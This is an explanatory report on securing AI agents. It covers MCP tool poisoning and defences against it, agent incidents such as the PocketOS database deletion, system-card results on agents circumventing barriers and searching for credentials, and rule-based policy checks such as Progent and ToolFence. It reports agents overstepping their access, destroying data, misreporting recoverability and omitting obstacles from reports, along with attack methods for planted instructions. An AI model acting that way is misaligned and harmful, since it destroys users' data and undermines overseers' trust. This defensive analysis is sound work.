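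*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) describes a system that limits what a dishonest tool can reveal, without trying to detect the tool. A signature identifies a program's publisher but doesn't show what the program does with data. The system runs each call in temporary copies of the tool, and a copy that can contact a given destination receives only data that the destination is allowed to have. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs with this system. Under the other defences they tested, they detected it in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs.

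To use this system, the deployer must label its data and run the tool on its own machines. The shop can't do this with the courier's server, which runs elsewhere, so its best protection is to send it less data. If `track_parcel` receives only a parcel number, the courier can't pass on the customer's name or order history.

### Keeping servers apart

A hash comparison won't stop shadowing if the harmful instruction was in the description from the start. Shadowing is possible because the model reads every server's schemas in one context. Hosts commonly prefix each tool's name with the server's name, which prevents confusion when two servers both offer a tool called `search`. Prefixes don't prevent shadowing, because a malicious description can refer to the prefixed name just as easily.

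*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, in a simplified formal model of the email attack, that restricting the server that supplied the description is not enough either. If the host blocks only the malicious server's tools, the attack still works because the harmful call goes to the trusted email tool. Blocking every action except sending to the user's chosen recipient stops the attack. However, the agent reads tool descriptions at the start of the session, so this restriction would apply from then on, and the agent could do little else.

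A deployer can avoid that drawback by keeping the untrusted description out of the context. The simplest way is to connect only the servers a task needs. The shop could also write its own description of `track_parcel` and have ordinary code contact the courier. If that code accepts only a few fixed answers, such as "in transit" or "delivered", none of the courier's wording reaches the model. The courier could still report the wrong status, but it couldn't influence how the agent sends email. This approach suits tools with simple answers better than tools that return long documents. For those, a gateway that checks each call can at least block an email to an unexpected address.

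### ShieldMCP

Yergattikar (2026) tested several of these checks together in ShieldMCP, a proxy between an agent and its servers. The paper, *Securing the Tool Layer*, appeared in the industry track of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing. Yergattikar grouped the most important attack techniques from SAFE-MCP, an open catalogue of more than 80, into five families.

Before the agent starts planning, ShieldMCP compares each tool definition with a record of vetted tools and searches the definition for invisible characters. A small classifier, trained on 8,400 harmless and 3,200 malicious descriptions, then checks for hidden instructions. ShieldMCP holds suspicious descriptions for a person to review. If the hash of a description changes between sessions, the user has to authorise the tool again. ShieldMCP also checks the arguments and results of each call.

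The evaluation used 25 ordinary servers, 15 malicious ones and 487 attack cases. Yergattikar ran each case three times on each of five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Pattern matching | Second model as judge | ShieldMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 74.1% | 58.3% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
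| Instructions in tool results | 47.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Chains of several tools | 91.3% | 84.7% | 42.1% | 14.2% |

ShieldMCP reduced performance only slightly in ordinary use. Agents completed 96.8% of 200 legitimate tasks with it and 98.5% without it, and it added a median of 118 milliseconds to each call. Some of the additional failures occurred when the classifier flagged legitimate tools with unusually long descriptions.

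An attacker who knew how ShieldMCP worked would probably do better than these figures suggest, as Yergattikar acknowledges. The classifier was also trained only on English descriptions. Some of the malicious servers changed their behaviour over time, but the paper gives no separate success rate for rug pulls. The hash check should catch any rug pull that alters a description, whichever model the agent uses, but like the shop's check, it misses changes in behaviour that leave the description the same.

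The rates without a defence differ greatly from those in MCP Security Bench, where instructions in descriptions succeeded in 20.2% of cases on average. The two studies tested different models, but that is not the only reason. GPT-4o-mini followed such instructions 2.6% of the time in MCP Security Bench, but 61.8% of the time in an earlier benchmark that Yergattikar cites. The wording of an attack and the design of a test evidently affect the success rate a great deal, so a deployer shouldn't treat a low rate on one benchmark as a property of the model.

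### What the current specification requires

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Under the current version, servers must return their available tools when a client asks, and must not vary the list between connections. A server that follows this rule will therefore show the same tools at any given time to a reviewer and a user with the same permissions. A server can break the rule, but comparing hashes on the user's host would reveal the difference.

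Clients must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional hints, such as that a tool only reads data or may make destructive changes. The protocol's general principles call for the same caution with descriptions of a tool's behaviour. But a host can't fully follow this advice by labelling a description as untrusted, because the model still has to read it to use the tool.

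Other protections are only recommendations. Servers should notify subscribed clients when their tools change, and applications should make clear to users which tools the model can see. Hosts that combine several servers should distinguish tools with the same name, but shouldn't rely on the names servers give themselves to do so, because two servers can use the same name.

The specification's rules for tools don't require hosts to store hashes, verify signatures or ask for fresh approval when a definition changes. A proposal to add hash pinning, SEP-1766, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that decided to implement pinning without waiting for the proposal. Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and altered definitions within two weeks of its original demonstration (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025), so deployers can already get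 these checks.

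## Destructive actions without an attacker, and how to make them reversible

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved, so checks on tool definitions, which guard against text written to mislead an agent, could not have helped.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning the key it presented was not the one the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

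To do that, it needed access to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the provider instructions. The agent sent one deletion request. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the request also removed the volume's backups and took nine seconds.

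PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the volume was shared with production or reading Railway's documentation. A model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request. The agent also quoted a rule it was supposed to follow, against running destructive commands in git (the program most developers use to track versions of their code) unless the user asked for them. The rule was in the context but did not prevent the deletion, and it covered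 only git, while the request went to a cloud provider.

### Two accounts of the token and the backups

Crane and Railway agree on what the token could do but not on whose fault that was. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing on Railway's site warned him it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab replied for Railway a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explained that the token gave access to the customer's whole account, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

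A narrower token might not have saved the database. The limits Abdelwahab describes for these tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it permits. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in production, so it might also have been used to delete the production volume.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane said Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so deleting the data also deleted the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had used an old API route, and that deleting through this route made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case a data centre fails.

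The data still existed. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of being in touch with Crane. By then, about two days had passed since the deletion. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab said which copy Railway used. During those two days, PocketOS couldn't use its backups whether they were gone or only hidden, because a customer can't restore a backup that the dashboard doesn't show.

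### Similar losses

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on Replit, a coding platform, had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried. Replit responded by separating its users' development databases from their production ones.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a developer's September 2026 report that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The report appeared on Reddit but is no longer there, so the claim depends on one person's account. In the third case, which involved no programming, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*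 reports that it deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

PocketOS, Lemkin and Baude recovered their data from a copy that the agent had not destroyed. Lemkin and Crane believed for a while that no such copy existed.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for protecting companies' data and AI systems, so it benefits from a high number, and its summary gives no criteria for what counts as a case. Calculating a rate would also require an estimate of how many tasks agents completed over the same period. The figure suggests that the PocketOS incident was not isolated, as the other three cases already show.

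### Why one mistake was enough

The PocketOS agent was apparently wrong about its environment. The deletion request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows production and staging are different even where the API treats them alike, but an agent may not make that distinction. Staff also make this mistake, but a person about to delete a disk usually has some other reason to know whose data is on it.

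Before that, the agent had met an obstacle and looked for a way round it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, reports how often OpenAI's models do this. In one test, each run begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI turned off other safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Still, 19% is a lot for a model that OpenAI calls much better behaved than the last one.

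The agent could act on its mistake because somebody had left a powerful token within its reach. Better models may not solve this problem. When OpenAI had Astra redo tasks from its own staff, it flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials. In one of these tasks, a user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as if it were that service.

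Finally, nothing delayed the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. This made some sense when most API calls came from scripts. A programmer writes a script and often tests it before using it, so someone has usually decided on a deletion before the script requests it. An agent may compose the request a second before sending it, without anyone reviewing it.

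Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Many users on X blamed PocketOS, and Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. All of them had a point, since the database would have survived if the agent had asked first, if the token had not allowed deletion, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. But PocketOS could not have added the delay itself, whereas Railway was able to add it for every customer at once and did so the same week.

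### Making deletion reversible

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's customers can apply the same idea to tools they write.

#### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a request to delete data only marks it for removal. The service disconnects the data, so it seems to be gone, but a separate job doesn't erase it until a waiting period ends. Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion.

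Suppose the online shop asks its agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent takes the two Dana Lees for one person. If the shop's developers have built a delay into the deletion tool, the tool might return this:

```json
{
  "status": "scheduled",
  "environment": "production",
  "record": "customer 20417, Dana Lee",
  "open_orders": 1,
  "erased_after_hours": 48
}
```

The result enters the agent's context, so the agent may notice that this customer is waiting for a parcel. If it doesn't, the shop's staff have two days to hear from the second Dana and restore her record.

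The agent must not have permission to shorten the waiting period or erase the data early, because it could then bypass the delay. Like any reference monitor, the delay must also cover every route to the data, but Railway's did not.

Someone also has to notice the deletion before the waiting period ends. PocketOS noticed immediately because its customers could no longer work, but a company might not miss an archive of old invoices until its next tax return. A longer waiting period gives the company more time to notice, but it requires more storage and keeps data that customers may have asked the company to erase.

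Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is true of deleting a volume through the API. But an agent that has the database's password can still empty tables or overwrite records with ordinary queries, without deleting the volume. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't prevent this, so the company also needs backups.

#### Staged changes

Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and applies none of them until the user presses a button to deploy. Before that, the user can review a diff, a list of what the changes would add, alter and remove, and discard any of them. If the PocketOS agent had had to work this way, the diff might have looked something like this:

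```diff
  Environment: production
- Volume: customer database (in use)
```

A developer who expected a small repair in staging would be unlikely to approve that. The provider has to generate the diff from its own records for it to be reliable, because an agent that wrongly treats a volume as part of staging will describe it that way.

Staging changes does little to prevent a deletion if the agent can also deploy them, because the agent only has to make a second request. Railway's own assistant stages all destructive operations for the user to review. This leaves open who should review them and how to keep reviewers from approving everything. Crane suggested making the user type the name of the volume, but an agent can do that too. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, is better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

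Programmers already have something similar for code. When an agent edits files under version control, they can look at a diff and go back to any saved version. This doesn't protect files that nobody has saved to the repository, or the repository's own history if the agent can delete the folder that contains it.

#### Separate environments

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the agent found a token that worked in both. To keep environments apart, a company has to give each one its own credentials, and preferably its own account with the provider. A request made with staging credentials then fails if it targets a production volume, even if the agent mistook that volume for a staging one. The company also has to keep production tokens off any computer where an agent works on staging.

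Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other team members can't view its settings or logs, but those members can still trigger a deployment by submitting new code. An agent working under a team member's account could therefore damage production data by submitting a faulty database schema change, and the company would need to review code changes to catch it.

Railway recommends its MCP server for agents. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server also doesn't help if the agent finds a token on disk and calls the API directly, as happened at PocketOS.

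#### Backups the agent can't reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. One way to ensure this is to send copies to a storage account at a different provider, using a credential that can add files but can't change or remove existing ones. A person keeps the credential that can remove them and never stores it on a machine where agents run. This also limits what an attacker can destroy after taking over the agent.

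The older a company's latest backup, the more data it loses. At PocketOS, the latest backup was three months old. A company that depends on today's bookings needs backups at least every few hours. It should also practise restoring them, or it may learn during an outage, as Crane did, that it doesn't know where they are.

Baude's Dropbox folder worked as a backup, although Dropbox's main purpose is to sync files across devices. A sync service normally copies deletions to every device too. It helps after an accident because it keeps deleted files for a limited time, which is another form of delayed deletion.

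### Actions that nobody can undo

These remedies work only for data that the company controls. Once the shop's agent has emailed one Dana Lee's home address to the other, a backup can't undo the disclosure. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't make her forget the address. The same is true of documents an agent has shared with outsiders or published. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it has no such fix for a leaked medical history.

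If the agent makes a payment, the shop may be able to get its money back, but only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. If the agent orders goods, the supplier may accept a cancellation until they ship. Engineers call a step like a refund a compensating action because it offsets the first action without erasing it.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a short time. The shop could have `send_reply` hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes, and it could release refunds once a day after someone has looked through the list. Customers would wait longer, which the shop may accept for refunds but not for a question about opening hours. Where it can't accept a delay, it has to prevent the wrong action, either with a check before the call or with an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

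### How often agents do this in tests

OpenAI tests its models for harmful mistakes in simulated office work. The agents use realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers deliberately give them ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and resources that are easy to confuse, but every task can be completed safely.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase or before sending certain messages. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often each model caused a bad outcome.

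| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
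| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the rates for single outcomes are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only on tasks where that outcome was possible. OpenAI does not report how many trials it ran, so small differences, such as the slight rise in Astra's exfiltration rate with the policy, may be due to chance.

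The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. Astra took no destructive actions even without it. Most of Astra's remaining failures were payments, disclosures and messages, which delayed deletion and backups can't reverse. A company that uses a model like Astra for office work should therefore prioritize checks on outgoing payments and data, but it still needs backups.

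Like the rule about git commands at PocketOS, the confirmation policy is only text in the agent's context. OpenAI trains Astra to follow the policy, however, which probably makes it more dependable than a rule that a user adds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra next generation work* describes separate controls that administrators can set, such as a list of approved websites.

According to the same announcement, Astra caused unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 89% less often than Sol. The overall rates in the system card give a smaller reduction compared with Sol, 82% without the policy and 63% with it, so the announcement probably used a different version of the test. Sol was also easy to beat. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, notes that Sol was much worse in this area than Anthropic's models.

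#### Test rates and ordinary use

The testers chose situations in which mistakes were likely, so the 3.0% rate doesn't mean that Astra causes harm in three of every hundred ordinary tasks. For its always-on agents, called dots, OpenAI picked harder cases from the same kind of test and reported a rate of 0.84%. That figure counts only severe outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the 3.0%, and OpenAI warns that it doesn't necessarily represent ordinary use.

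OpenAI got closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. The new model regenerated the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged Astra in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%).

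At Astra's rate, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day would have about six such incidents daily. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's engineers may use agents differently from other people, and the monitor can be wrong. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the replay will understate its real rate. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks in which either model voiced such a suspicion were excluded, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

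Agents that work for longer may also lose track of what they are allowed to do. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in one environment, where the limits of their authority often changed without being explicitly announced. The agents overstepped those limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. The violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, were moderate, and none caused a severe breach.

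In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported results for the next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including tests of agents at work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, so its good results are harder to interpret. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to the user. With delayed deletion, a user who isn't told that the agent ran into trouble has less reason to check what it deleted before the 48 hours are over.

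## Rules that check each tool call before it runs

A backup can't undo an email to the wrong Dana, so the shop needs a policy check, ordinary code that applies fixed rules to each call before it runs. No model interprets the rules, so a poisoned ticket can't change how the check applies them. The hard part is writing rules that stop harmful calls and still let the agent do its job.

### The steps of a policy check

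When the model proposes a call, the check goes through six steps:

1. The host sends the proposed call to the check instead of to the tool.
2. The check puts the arguments into a standard form, so that `Dana@Example.com` and `dana@example.com` count as the same address.
3. It adds facts that the model doesn't control, namely the user the agent is working for, the current task and the agent's earlier calls.
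4. It compares the call and these facts with the rules.
5. It allows the call, denies it, or escalates it to a person or a second model.
6. It records the call, the decision and the rule behind it. After a denial, the agent receives an error message with the reason.

Let *c* be the proposed call, *t* the task (including its user) and *h* the history of earlier calls. The policy check is then a function *D*(*c*, *t*, *h*) whose value is allow, deny or escalate. In outline:

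```
check(call, task, history):
    call  = normalise(call)
    rules = the rules for call.tool
    if any forbid rule matches:          decision = deny
    else if any escalate rule matches:   decision = escalate
    else if any allow rule matches:      decision = allow
    else:                                decision = deny
    record(call, task, decision)
    return decision
```

Forbid rules come first, so an allow rule can never override one. The final `else` denies any call that no rule covers. This stops harmful calls the developers didn't foresee, but it also blocks useful calls they forgot to allow. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also puts forbid rules first and denies calls by default.

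Once the check allows a call, the host should run the normalised version rather than the original. Otherwise the tool might interpret an argument differently from the check, for example by following a file path into another folder.

### A policy for the support agent

The shop could start with five rules:

```
forbid    send_reply      when to != task.customer_email
escalate  send_reply      when history contains a reply
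allow     send_reply      when ticket_id == task.ticket_id
allow     query_database  when customer_id == task.customer_id
allow     read_ticket     when ticket_id == task.ticket_id
```

The values that begin with `task` come from the ticket system, so the model can't change them. The table traces two calls. The agent proposes one while answering Dana's question about her parcel, and the other after reading an attacker's ticket with instructions to look up other customers.

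| | Reply to Dana | Query after the poisoned ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ticket T-4821, customer 20417, `dana@example.com` | Ticket T-4822, customer 20731 |
| Proposed call | `send_reply`, ticket T-4821, to `Dana@Example.com` | `query_database`, customer 20417 |
| Forbid rules | No match, because the normalised addresses are equal | None for this tool |
| Escalate rules | No match, because this is the first reply | None for this tool |
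| Allow rules | Match | No match, because 20417 is not 20731 |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The rule for `query_database` also prevents the mix-up between the two Danas.

This rule is short only because `query_database` takes a customer number. If the tool accepted any database query, the check would have to work out which rows a query could return. Rules for a shell are even harder to write, because one command can start a program that performs many actions. None of the five rules checks the body of the reply, so a false answer sent to the right customer would pass.

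### Where the rules come from

#### Written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, a rule can make the agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model re-examine its plan. Calls that trigger no rule go ahead, so AgentSpec stops only the dangers that someone has written a rule for.

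Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for, and excluding them, the rules flagged about 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks added only milliseconds of delay.

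The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, which a developer wouldn't have. OpenAI's o1 model, given a tenth of the coding cases as examples, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. The dangerous instruction came from the user in all these tests, so the tests don't show how well hand-written rules stop planted instructions.

#### Written by a model for each task

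A single policy for everything a general assistant might do has to be broad. Progent therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request, before the agent reads any outside data. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for those tasks to the policy. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows this instruction, it will also propose adding `send_email`.

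Progent applies a policy change automatically only if the new policy allows no tool calls that the current one blocks. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the solver finds a newly allowed call, someone has to approve the change.

The Slack tools, which the task needs, and the attacker's `send_email` are both expansions, so the solver can't distinguish between them and the approver has to. But only 6% of updates required approval on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in tool results.

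With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark that includes planted instructions, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before. They approved every expansion in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the low rates reflect the quality of the policies the model wrote. Without updates, the initial policy reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

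*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar system, Conseca, which generates a policy from the user's request, trusted context and the tools' documentation. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. If it denies a call, the agent receives the reason and can propose another action or ask the user to confirm. Because Conseca writes the policy when the request arrives, text that the agent reads later can't loosen it, but the policy also can't account for useful information the agent learns later, such as the contents of Alice's list.

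#### Fixed rules over features that a model extracts

Some facts that matter for a decision are hard to compute with ordinary code, such as whether the recipient of an email came from the user or from a web page. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model answers narrow questions of this kind by choosing from a fixed set of values. Ordinary code fills in the rest of the record, and fixed rules then determine the decision. Some rules limit which tools the task can use, some apply to every task, and others set conditions, such as requiring approval when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

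Since the record has a limited number of possible values, a solver can check the rules before anyone uses them. For each safety requirement, it searches for a record for which the rules would violate it. If it finds one, the developers have to revise the rules. The solver can't check whether the model will fill in the record correctly. If planted text leads the model to label an attacker's address as the user's own, the rules will produce the wrong decision.

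The researchers compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks that require the agent to follow some legitimate third-party instructions. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
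|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent and ActGov both stopped most attacks, though few attacks succeeded even without a defence. They differed more in how much useful work they allowed on AgentDyn, where Progent blocked most of it. However, ActGov had an advantage because its rules were refined on half of the attack cases from each benchmark, over ten rounds with human review. With fewer rounds, half as many of those cases and no human review, the agent using ActGov completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules.

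### Permission for exact arguments

A rule that only lists permitted tools can't stop an attacker who misuses one of them. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill, planted text can change the recipient while leaving the payment tool and the amount the same. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions without seeing any outside text. Like Hardy's capabilities, each permission covers a particular action on a particular resource. For a payment, it might contain:

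```json
{
  "tool": "send_money",
  "recipient": "BillPay",
  "amount": 100,
  "uses": 1
}
```

ToolFence can require an argument to equal a value from the request, or to come from a specified field in an earlier tool's result. It doesn't restrict harmless arguments. Ordinary code then checks each call against the permissions, the number of uses left and the stage of the task. If the permissions allow one payment to BillPay, the code blocks a second one and any payment to another account. If the agent needs a call that the permissions don't cover, an isolated reviewer model decides whether to add a permission.

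Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives the results with Alibaba's Qwen3-max, again including completion rates for tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
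| ASB: text in tool results and memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: text in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

The checks on arguments provide much of the protection. When the researchers removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. In another experiment, they collected 285 unauthorised calls, many of them built to violate a particular limit. Permissions that named only the tool let through 89% of these calls. When the permissions also restricted the source of each argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses, only five calls got through. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account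 as a new landlord's, and a rule that accepts account details from the user's request can't protect a user who has already been deceived.

### Information and authority

A document can contain a valid email address without giving the agent permission to send messages to that address. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats such text as permission. Under its rule, outside text can inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action.

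AIRGuard translates each call into a common form that lists the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then looks for a grant of authority that covers the action. A grant specifies who issued it, which agent may use it, on which targets and for how long. A web page or a tool result can't issue a grant. Authority for a single step can be narrower than authority for the whole task but never wider.

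AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions. A high risk can make its decision stricter, but a low risk can't justify a call that lacks authority. AIRGuard can allow or block a call, ask the user, inspect a script before running it or run it in isolation.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, which has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in skills and helper files, and 50 ordinary tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 88% to 84%. Task completion fell more on DTAP-150, a set of 150 tasks in areas such as finance, law and file management. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attack success there fell from 18% to 6%, and task completion fell from 94% to 76%. With two other defences, attack success was slightly lower, at 4% and 5%, but the agent completed only 52% and 42% of the ordinary tasks.

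The researchers also tried giving the policy to the model only as a prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, and the agent still completed 86% of ordinary tasks. When AIRGuard enforced the policy, attack success fell to 4% and task completion to 75%. The benchmark has only 100 attacks, so the drop to 17% may be due to chance, but the drop to 4% is too large to be explained by chance.

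Some of AIRGuard's successes were imprecise. In one published case, it disrupted an attack by refusing to let the agent read a list of vendors, although it let the agent read seven similar files. Most of the attacks that still worked on the two GPT models did so because AIRGuard didn't classify the decisive action as dangerous.

### Microsoft's toolkit for deployers

Deployers can use an existing policy check, such as Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. It sits between an MCP client and its servers, and can also cover other kinds of call. Deployers write the rules in YAML, a common format for settings, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages for access policies. The toolkit checks each call against these rules before it runs, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. Microsoft measured a delay of less than a millisecond for typical sets of rules, far less than a call to a language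 model takes.

The toolkit has several features that the research systems lack. Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls when the agent violates a rule and can recover with good behaviour. An operator can shut down an agent immediately. The toolkit records every attempted call, decision and outcome in a log whose entries are linked by hashes, so later tampering leaves a trace. It also inspects tool results before the agent sees them.

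In April 2026 the toolkit was a public preview with adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks. The violation rate Microsoft published with it came from agents that had only written instructions, so it doesn't measure how well the toolkit works. The toolkit's effectiveness also depends on the rules, which each deployer has to supply.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Some attacks use only tool calls that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues give the example of planted text that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. The user asked the agent to choose a product, so a narrower rule would block the task as well as the attack. Progent also doesn't check the text of the agent's answers.

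Mistakes in the rules can also make them too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hand-written policies remain error-prone even with Progent's tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions. It warns that poisoned tool results could cause Progent's updates to loosen the policy. Requiring approval for every expansion addresses this, as long as the approver reads the requests.

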